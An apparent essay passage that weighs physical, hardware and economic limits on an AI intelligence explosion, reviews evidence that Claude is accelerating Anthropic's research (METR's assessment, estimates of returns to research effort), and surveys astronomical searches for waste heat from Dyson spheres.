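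Superconducting circuits also need a refrigerator to keep them cold. Cooling lowers the Landauer limit, but even an ideal refrigerator that released the heat into a warm room would use enough energy to cancel that gain exactly.

### Growth in compute and power

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 was second, with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site was third, with 824. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

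Since 2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, which implies that efficiency improved by about 43% a year, close to the long-run trend. Most of the growth came from building bigger sites, which is closer to Hutter's outward explosion than to his inward one.

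Judging by the sites already under construction, the power record will probably grow more slowly. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The record will then have taken about 16 months to double, unless a company announces and finishes a larger site first.

Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before the Rubin chips, which were not yet in the sales data. Growth is still very fast, but its percentage rate has fallen, whereas hyperbolic growth requires that rate to rise.

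Counting operations may understate how much computers have improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that installed chips' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Distant limits and near ones

Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the three people who made the silicon estimate, also think that fundamental limits are too distant to matter this century. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they give a 1 to 10% chance that fundamental physics would prevent AI from raising world economic growth above 30% a year. They estimate that physics allows 10^40 operations a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive.

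The computer scientist Tim Dettmers reached a very different conclusion in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He starts by arguing that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the data still have to travel from memory, and larger memories are slower because they are further from the processor. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with ten times the arithmetic capacity, but couldn't supply data fast enough to use it.

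In his view, chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that designers can make only once, such as faster memory and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements in how chips work together in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". After that, each step would require exponentially more resources. A superintelligence would face the same constraint, so he calls runaway self-improvement a fantasy.

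The power needed for 10^40 operations a year shows that the two sides are talking about different limits:

- At the Landauer limit, with eight bits erased per operation, it would take about 7 × 10^12 watts, roughly a third of all the energy people use now.
- At the silicon limit, it would take 7 × 10^16 watts, about 40% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
- With Rubin chips, it would take more than 100 times all of that sunlight.

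Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore describing what some future technology could do, and Dettmers what companies can build and afford in the next few years. Both could be right, since fundamental limits could be very far away even if progress stalls for decades because nobody can replace silicon.

But the measurements don't support a halt as early as Dettmers predicts. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of AI chips has risen by 36% a year, but newer chips also cost more, so this doesn't directly refute his claim about performance per dollar. The rise in capacity for running agents is better evidence, because that work depends heavily on moving data. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises up to ten times more output per megawatt from Rubin than from the previous generation, though that is a manufacturer's best case.

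Better software could also get more out of existing chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Dan Fu's reply to the hardware-wall argument. Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software, argues that AI developers leave much of present chips' capacity unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold improvement.

Dettmers makes a stronger case about one-off gains. Most of Rubin's advantage over the H100 in operations per joule comes from using four-bit numbers, and designers can't keep halving the number of bits. His comparison with the brain is weaker. He argues that human brains can't grow larger because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy for two larger ones. Data centres don't have that limit, and New Carlisle could draw as much power as 50 million brains.

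Predictions about engineering limits have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Markov recalls that the chip industry once forecast processors running at 10 gigahertz, but heat kept them at 3 to 4. A standard rule of optics suggested that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres couldn't print features smaller than about 70 nanometres, but engineers found ways round it and used that light to make the generation of chips called 14-nanometre.

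By a rough calculation, ordinary silicon could support another 11 to 12 years of growth in AI computing at 2.5-fold a year. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, a little under 1% of the world's average electricity generation. Using all of the world's electricity would allow a bit more than a hundredfold increase, and reaching the silicon limit would allow another 340-fold, for a total of about 40,000-fold. A shortage of money or factories, or competing uses of electricity, would probably slow growth well before it reached that total.

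On a fixed power supply, silicon has only about eight doublings left. In Solomonoff's series, these would take all of the four years except the last six days. Better algorithms could still get more intelligence out of each operation, and these hardware measurements don't limit how much.

The last row of the table uses a different measure because Lloyd's limit applies to speed per kilogram, not to energy efficiency. A rack of 72 Rubin chips weighs roughly 1.5 tonnes, so it performs about 1.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second per kilogram.

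| Level | Value | Multiple of present level | Doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule | 1 | 0 |
| Silicon limit (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule | 340 | 8 |
| Landauer limit at room temperature, 8 bits per operation | 4.4 × 10^19 operations per joule | 3 million | 22 |
| Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second per kilogram | 3 × 10^35 | 118 |

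## Observation of AI systems doing AI research

Better algorithms can get more intelligence out of the same chips, and AI systems now do part of the work of finding those algorithms. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the speedup should be visible in AI companies' records. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic.

### AI's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the increase is more trustworthy than the 26% figure itself. Lenient ratings might turn a true figure of 15% into 26%, but the ratings of February's work would probably have been lenient too.

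The share of the work that AI leads is also not a measure of how much AI speeds the work up. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, one task after another, and AI takes over 26 days' worth of tasks and finishes them instantly. The project still takes 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. AI has to take over at least half the work to double the speed, and at least 90% to raise it tenfold. Small increases matter more as the share approaches 100%, so going from 98% to 99% doubles the greatest possible speed-up, from 50-fold to 100-fold.

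*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But companies presumably hand over the easiest tasks first, so the last tenth of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

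Judgement seems to be one of the harder parts of research to hand over to AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals. The company also compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, where 50% would mean they were equally good. The human may have chosen worse than usual at these points, so the result doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher overall.

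Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It is hard to tell how much faster that made the research. In a note on the question, METR (2026), the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, works through two possibilities:

- Code can't replace other work, such as thinking of experiments. Researchers write code at least 23 times faster but spend only about a third as long on it, which frees time for everything else. Overall, they get 2.75 times as much done.
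- Code can replace most other work. Researchers write only 4.2 times as much code per hour, but they spend nearly twice as long writing it.

Both produce eight times as much code, so the count alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up don't settle the matter either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about fourfold, but they think this estimate is very likely too high. METR found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then,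 but people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

### How much faster the models are improving

A more direct approach is to measure the models themselves. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

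The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

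Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's version of the index corresponds to about 17% more training compute. A steady rise in points therefore means exponential growth in the compute that the same performance would once have needed. If the points start to rise twice as fast, the exponential rate doubles. Both the early part of a hyperbola and a single step up to a faster exponential would look like this. To distinguish them, METR would need to see whether the rate keeps rising, and it has only about a year of data since the change.

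METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and says faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. They disagree about the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles what researchers can do and the company doubles its experimental compute to keep them busy, progress doubles, but 45% of the gain (measured in logarithms) comes from the compute. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions would leave 44% for AI.

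This is partly a question of accounting, because in Tadepalli's argument the company buys the extra compute only because AI has made compute more useful. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because a loop that needs twice as many chips every time it doubles its speed can't run on software alone.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't currently check this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks.

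The uncertainty also affects Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration": progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said its research was significantly faster with AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The benchmark data alone can't show whether the company is above or below 2, because their plausible range is 1.3 to 3.

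### Estimates of the returns parameter

Even a real doubling doesn't show that the loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips. In the growth models, such acceleration requires r to be above 1.

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from past research. In Jones's equation, growing research effort raises the growth rate of technology, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. If growth is steady, the two effects cancel, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio λ/β therefore equals technology's growth rate divided by effort's growth rate. Tom Davidson of Forethought and his co-authors call this ratio r. It differs from the exponent 1 + λ − β used earlier, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

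In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2 as their central value for this ratio in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Progress in chess software is unusually well documented, but chess programs are only one kind of software, and their estimates for several other kinds were above 1.

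For AI itself, the answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. They assume research effort has roughly tripled each year, in line with growth in staff and chips. The table applies that assumption to four of the estimates. The last column shows how much each extra point on Epoch's index would have to increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

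| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

The last column is based on a feedback loop in which better algorithms raise a model's score, and a better model adds to research effort, which improves the algorithms again. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points, so if λ/β is 1, each point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

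Cunningham and colleagues test this by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If engineers now work four times as fast, their speed has risen by about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. This is below 15%, so the researchers conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

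But 9% is above the figure in the last row, so anyone who accepts the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress could use the same survey and benchmark scores to argue that the loop is already self-sustaining.

The loop could also be weaker, because labour is only part of what goes into research. If labour accounts for a third of the cost, as one study of model training found, a fourfold speed-up of engineers adds only about 3% to research effort per point, which is too little in every row. The loop is then about five times too weak to meet the 15% requirement, or about eleven times too weak if engineers really work only twice as fast. Naam (2026) also draws on this model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

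An average over the whole period can also hide a recent change. If the first 12 of the 16 points doubled engineers' speed and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent figure would be about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

All these estimates come from years in which compute also grew very fast. Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones, so part of the past progress may have depended on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which, for a given amount of compute, better algorithms stop helping past some point. In that case, an AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful improvements, even if the historical value of λ/β was well above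 1. But researchers may have found improvements that suit large models only because they expected to train large models, and with fixed compute they would look for other kinds.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Forethought argues that once AI systems do all the research, they could go from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years through better software alone. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls a shortage of compute the best objection to this argument. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it.

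Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. The table shows how much faster research would go if the number of researchers grew while compute stayed fixed, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
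|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the speed of research, however many AI researchers there are.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6. The estimate fell to around zero when they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed each year to run an experiment at the scale of the best current models. The same data therefore put AI research in either the last row or the first, depending on what counts as an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

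The first row looks too pessimistic. Extra researchers could catch mistakes before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully, and stop bad runs early. They could also test ideas on small models, though this works only if the results carry over to large ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to go twice as fast. This is close to the third row, where five times as many researchers would make progress 2.2 times as fast. The paper says that in the AI Futures Project's model, they would have to work about eight times as fast.

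An experiment could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, using AI systems in place of some of the people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers might misjudge this, as the programmers misjudged their speed, but outsiders don't yet have even these estimates.

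Data might also be scarce. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering is largely a one-time gain, though AI could help produce new training tasks. Forethought replies that better software means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so forecasts of a software explosion don't assume an ever-growing supply of data. This answers the worry about quantity but is less convincing for skills that people have never written down.

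### Observed generation times

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives only rough orders of magnitude for generation times, from seconds to decades. The leading American companies don't publish the lengths of their latest training runs, so the best public measurements are older ones from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published unusually detailed accounts of its models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Post-training then improves its reasoning and behaviour.

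| Step | Approximate time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 8 days | DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 2025 |
| Pretraining | Just under 2 months | DeepSeek's V3, 2024 |
| Making an advanced chip | 3 months or more | Typical time in the factory |
| New generation of AI chips | 2 years | NVIDIA's chips since 2022 |
| New way of printing chips | About 30 years | Extreme ultraviolet light, from laboratory tests in the 1980s to mass production around 2019 |

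These times cover only single steps. A full loop also includes thinking of an improvement, testing it, and deploying the new model.

Pretraining is the slowest step in the table for a loop that changes only software. Post-training can be repeated several times during one pretraining run, but it can improve only what the underlying model can already support. If better AI also requires better chips, the loop takes years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the wider economic loop, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips, to be slower than the software loop.

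Pretraining could physically take less than two months. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million chip-hours, spread over 2,048 chips. With 100,000 of the same chips, the run would take just over a day if the work could be divided perfectly. It would take longer in practice because each training step builds on the one before and the chips have to exchange results. Companies with that many chips usually choose to train a larger model for months. The time they take to produce each generation of models is therefore partly a business decision, and they could shorten it if speed became more valuable than size.

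If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in six days instead of 60, or spend the full 60 days training a better one. Forethought has considered a loop in which AI systems keep shortening the training of their successors. This loop could produce a singularity only if training time could become arbitrarily short.

The gains per run have also been modest so far. With six pretraining runs a year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is about 20% per run. Larger gains per run could therefore speed up growth a great deal, even if runs never became shorter.

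### Partial acceleration

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve slow it down. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the first process's compute to almost nothing but can't improve the second, the total only falls by about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

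They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. The loop needs only the skills that help with AI research, many of which involve work a computer can check. Those skills could accelerate while the ability to run a business or treat patients improves at the old pace. A company's benchmark scores could then look like an intelligence explosion even if people elsewhere noticed little change. Eventually the narrow systems might discover more general methods of learning, which would spread the acceleration to everything else.

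This possibility weakens METR's result as evidence about intelligence in general. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection with wider real-world abilities is uncertain. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### Forecasts and what they depend on

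The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards the faster view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His argument draws on AI's rapid progress in subjects where computers can check the answers, so it is strongest if AI research is mostly such a subject.

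Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The median forecast for full automation was 2040. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also argued in November that compute would stay scarce and that the present acceleration would turn out to be another S-curve.

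In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. A straight line on Epoch's index is exponential on another scale, so some of this disagreement may be only about units.

Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion soon. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, which recent experience supports. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. By October 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic was already around double the earlier pace. Mowshowitz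 reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These misses are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown, but we can't infer from them what r will be in two years.

None of these forecasts depends on a law of physics. Chips can still become hundreds of times more efficient, and physics doesn't set how long a training run takes or how many experiments a company can afford. The nearer limits are the engineering and money needed to build enough chips and power stations, and the need to test even excellent ideas by experiment. Companies and governments also limit the work when they require people to supervise it or refuse permission for a data centre. At least 20 American data-centre projects ended in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite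 from the Economist.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the speed of AI's effects would depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their argument is most convincing for hospitals, courts and schools, which change slowly whatever technology is available. An AI company that uses its own models has far fewer people to persuade, so its research could accelerate for some time before the rest of society had adopted even the previous generation of models.

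## Astronomical searches: whether advanced civilizations grow visible or vanish

The records of AI companies cover a few years of one civilization's history. If intelligence has arisen elsewhere, some of it has probably had millions or billions of years longer to approach its limits, and astronomers might be able to see the result.

Searches for advanced civilizations have so far found nothing. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everyone was, and in 1975 Michael Hart answered that humans are alone in the Milky Way. Settlers moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly 1% of its age, so any spacefaring species should have reached Earth long ago.

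Vinge suggested that older civilizations are so strange that people cannot interact with them. Bostrom disagreed, because he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a fast-moving wave. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so a mind could be incomprehensible and still build conspicuous things. Vinge's suggestion therefore better explains why no civilization has talked to us than why none has visibly altered the stars.

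The fastest expansions would be hard to see in progress, because the settlers follow closely behind the light from their starting point. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, settlers moving at 99% of the speed of light would already be here in 97% of the cases where that light has reached us. At half the speed of light, they would be here in 12.5% of those cases. People can only observe the sky from places the settlers haven't reached, so they should expect to see few of the fastest expansions.

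### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart turned the idea of vanishing civilizations into a specific theory, which he first presented to an academic audience in 2010, as Smart (2021) recalls in *The Goodness of the Universe*. His paper *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space". They compute with ever smaller, denser and more efficient machines until they end up in something like a black hole. This resembles Hutter's inward explosion, but Smart expects it to happen to every mature civilization. His argument has three main premises:

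1. The universe develops as well as evolves. Evolution is mostly unpredictable, but development keeps producing the same results, as when identical twins grow up alike.
2. Denser computing is better, and black holes may be ideal places to compute, learn, collect energy and merge with other civilizations.
3. Civilizations that stay in ordinary space are "developmental failures", which are very rare late in the life of any developing system.

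Smart also explains why nobody sends messages before leaving. One-way messages would make the civilizations that received them more alike, so advanced civilizations might consider it unethical to send them.

Lloyd's calculations give the second premise only limited support, because his black-hole computer was no faster than the one-litre version and had far less memory.

The third premise faces a more general objection. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) describes explaining the silence by some typical behaviour, such as transcendence or retreat into simulations, as a "monocultural fallacy". The explanation works only if every species behaves that way, and presumably every group within each species. If each of 1,000 civilizations independently had a 99% chance of transcending, the chance that all of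 them would do so is about 1 in 23,000.

Smart allows for exceptions, and expects brief broadcasts or subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. But the comparison with biological development doesn't hold for these exceptions. An embryo that fails to develop usually dies, whereas a civilization that failed to transcend could go on to fill its galaxy unless something stopped it.

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) make a milder proposal that doesn't involve black holes. In *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, they suggest that machine civilizations would prefer cold, dry conditions in space to the surface of a planet, and might communicate through quantum entanglement, which we couldn't detect. However, entanglement can't carry a message without an ordinary signal alongside it, and a machine that sends no messages still gives off heat. Machines replacing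 their makers wouldn't explain the silence either, since the machines could expand just as visibly.

### Why large-scale computing gives off heat

In 1960 Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilizations by their waste heat. A civilization could surround its star with a swarm of solar collectors, now known as a Dyson sphere. Unless it stores the energy indefinitely, everything that comes in must eventually go out again. Starlight arrives mostly as visible and near-infrared light, the computers turn it into heat as they work, and the swarm gives off that heat at longer infrared wavelengths. Astronomers write this balance as

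α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight absorbed, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat, and ν is energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio beams. All four are fractions of the available starlight. If ε and ν are negligible, a galaxy whose collectors absorb 20% of its starlight should give off the same amount of energy as extra infrared.

The balance holds for reversible computers too, though they would be fainter for the same amount of work.

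A complete sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 390 kelvin. A cooler sphere could erase more bits per joule, because the Landauer limit falls with temperature. But halving the temperature only doubles the erasures per joule, and it requires 16 times the area to radiate the same heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Nesting shells to reuse the heat, a design called a Matrioshka brain, brings little or no advantage for computing. Existing searches concentrate on temperatures between about 100 and 600 kelvin, so they could miss much hotter spheres.

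### Searches of other galaxies

In their G-HAT project ("Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies"), Wright and his co-authors mainly look for civilizations that use a large share of their galaxy's starlight. In part III of *The Ĝ Infrared Search*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies in images from WISE, an infrared satellite. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared waste heat. Fifty emitted enough mid-infrared light for the figure to exceed 50%, but dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

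Part V, by Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), uses a more sensitive method but covers only 129 galaxies. The team fitted each galaxy's brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. The shorter wavelengths show how many stars and how much dust a galaxy has, and therefore how much infrared it should give off naturally. To test the method, they added simulated waste heat to the data at levels from 0 to 50% of the starlight. They could detect waste heat at 4 to 5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few stars, but needed about 20% in spirals.

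None of the 129 real galaxies required waste heat to explain its light. In the tests, the method had recovered 112 of the 129 artificial signals at the 25% level. If 2.6% of galaxies had such civilizations, the chance of finding none in 112 would be about 5%. At the 5% level, the method recovered just 19 signals, so by the same calculation as many as 14.6% of galaxies could have civilizations of that size.

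In 2016, the astronomer Brian Lacki searched for a more extreme case, a whole galaxy hidden behind a screen barely warmer than empty space. The table compares the three searches.

| Search | Galaxies covered | Smallest share of starlight it could test | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 | 85% for a firm exclusion | None |
| Lacki | About 3 million | All of it, at very low temperatures | None |
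| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 4–5% in quiet galaxies, about 20% in spirals | None |

Even the most sensitive search would miss a civilization far larger than ours. Curtis and her co-authors imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on the Sun's surroundings. That astronomer would confidently detect humanity only after people had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years. Humanity now has about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels in space.

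### Searches of nearby stars

Astronomers can detect smaller projects around individual stars in the Milky Way. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven with unexplained infrared light. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. The light would fit partial Dyson spheres at 100 to 275 kelvin that captured 7 to 17% of the starlight.

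In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars, labelled H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. The ten stars otherwise looked like ordinary M dwarfs. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but the available spectra showed no signs of youth.

The infrared light could also have come from a dusty galaxy directly behind each star. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the relevant wavelengths, and less than about 12 at the other. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near three of the original seven stars. The stars are M dwarfs, which rarely produce detectable steady radio emission. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren,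 Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then compared the positions of the stars with the centres of the infrared light and looked for faint companions in older images.

Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope settled the cases of candidates D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each candidate. A Dyson sphere at the proposed temperature would appear less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so Webb would have shown a single point.

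| Candidates | Evidence for a background galaxy, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show one |
| G | High-resolution radio observations show one |
| B, C | Strong evidence in older images and infrared positions |
| A | Suggestive evidence from a radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence |
| I | No obvious sign |

Candidate D is a warning about the last row, because the older data had shown no clear contamination there either.

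The original team had underestimated how often such alignments would occur. By its figures, a star has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy. The team applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both of the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since other checks would have rejected many of those cases, but they think faint dusty galaxies could explain every candidate.

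### Waiting for a colder universe

Civilizations might also be quiet because they are saving energy. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. If dark energy stays constant, empty space will reach its lowest temperature in a little over a trillion years, and a joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as now. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might settle its region, store its resources and sleep until then.

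Stars would keep burning in the meantime, but fusion turns less than 1% of their mass into energy. Even a civilization that lost nearly everything while it slept would be far better off for waiting if the gain were really 10^30.

Charles Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, replied in 2019 with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel that waiting brings no such gain. The hypothesis assumes that a computer can discard unwanted bits only by heating the background. But a computer with a stock of blank memory can swap each unwanted bit for a blank one, which uses up one blank bit at any temperature. The present universe contains enormous amounts of matter far from its most disordered state, and this matter can serve as blank memory. The background temperature would make a difference only after those supplies ran out.

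I find the reply convincing. Without the huge gain, a sleeping civilization mainly risks losing matter that drifts out of reach or that somebody else takes. Civilizations might still wait for other reasons, but all of them would have to, which is the monocultural problem again.

### What a null result can show

There may be no other civilizations to find. In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord estimated the chance of this using the full range of scientific uncertainty about each step from star formation to the rise of technology. They put the chance that humans are alone at 53 to 99.6% for the Milky Way and 39 to 85% for the observable universe.

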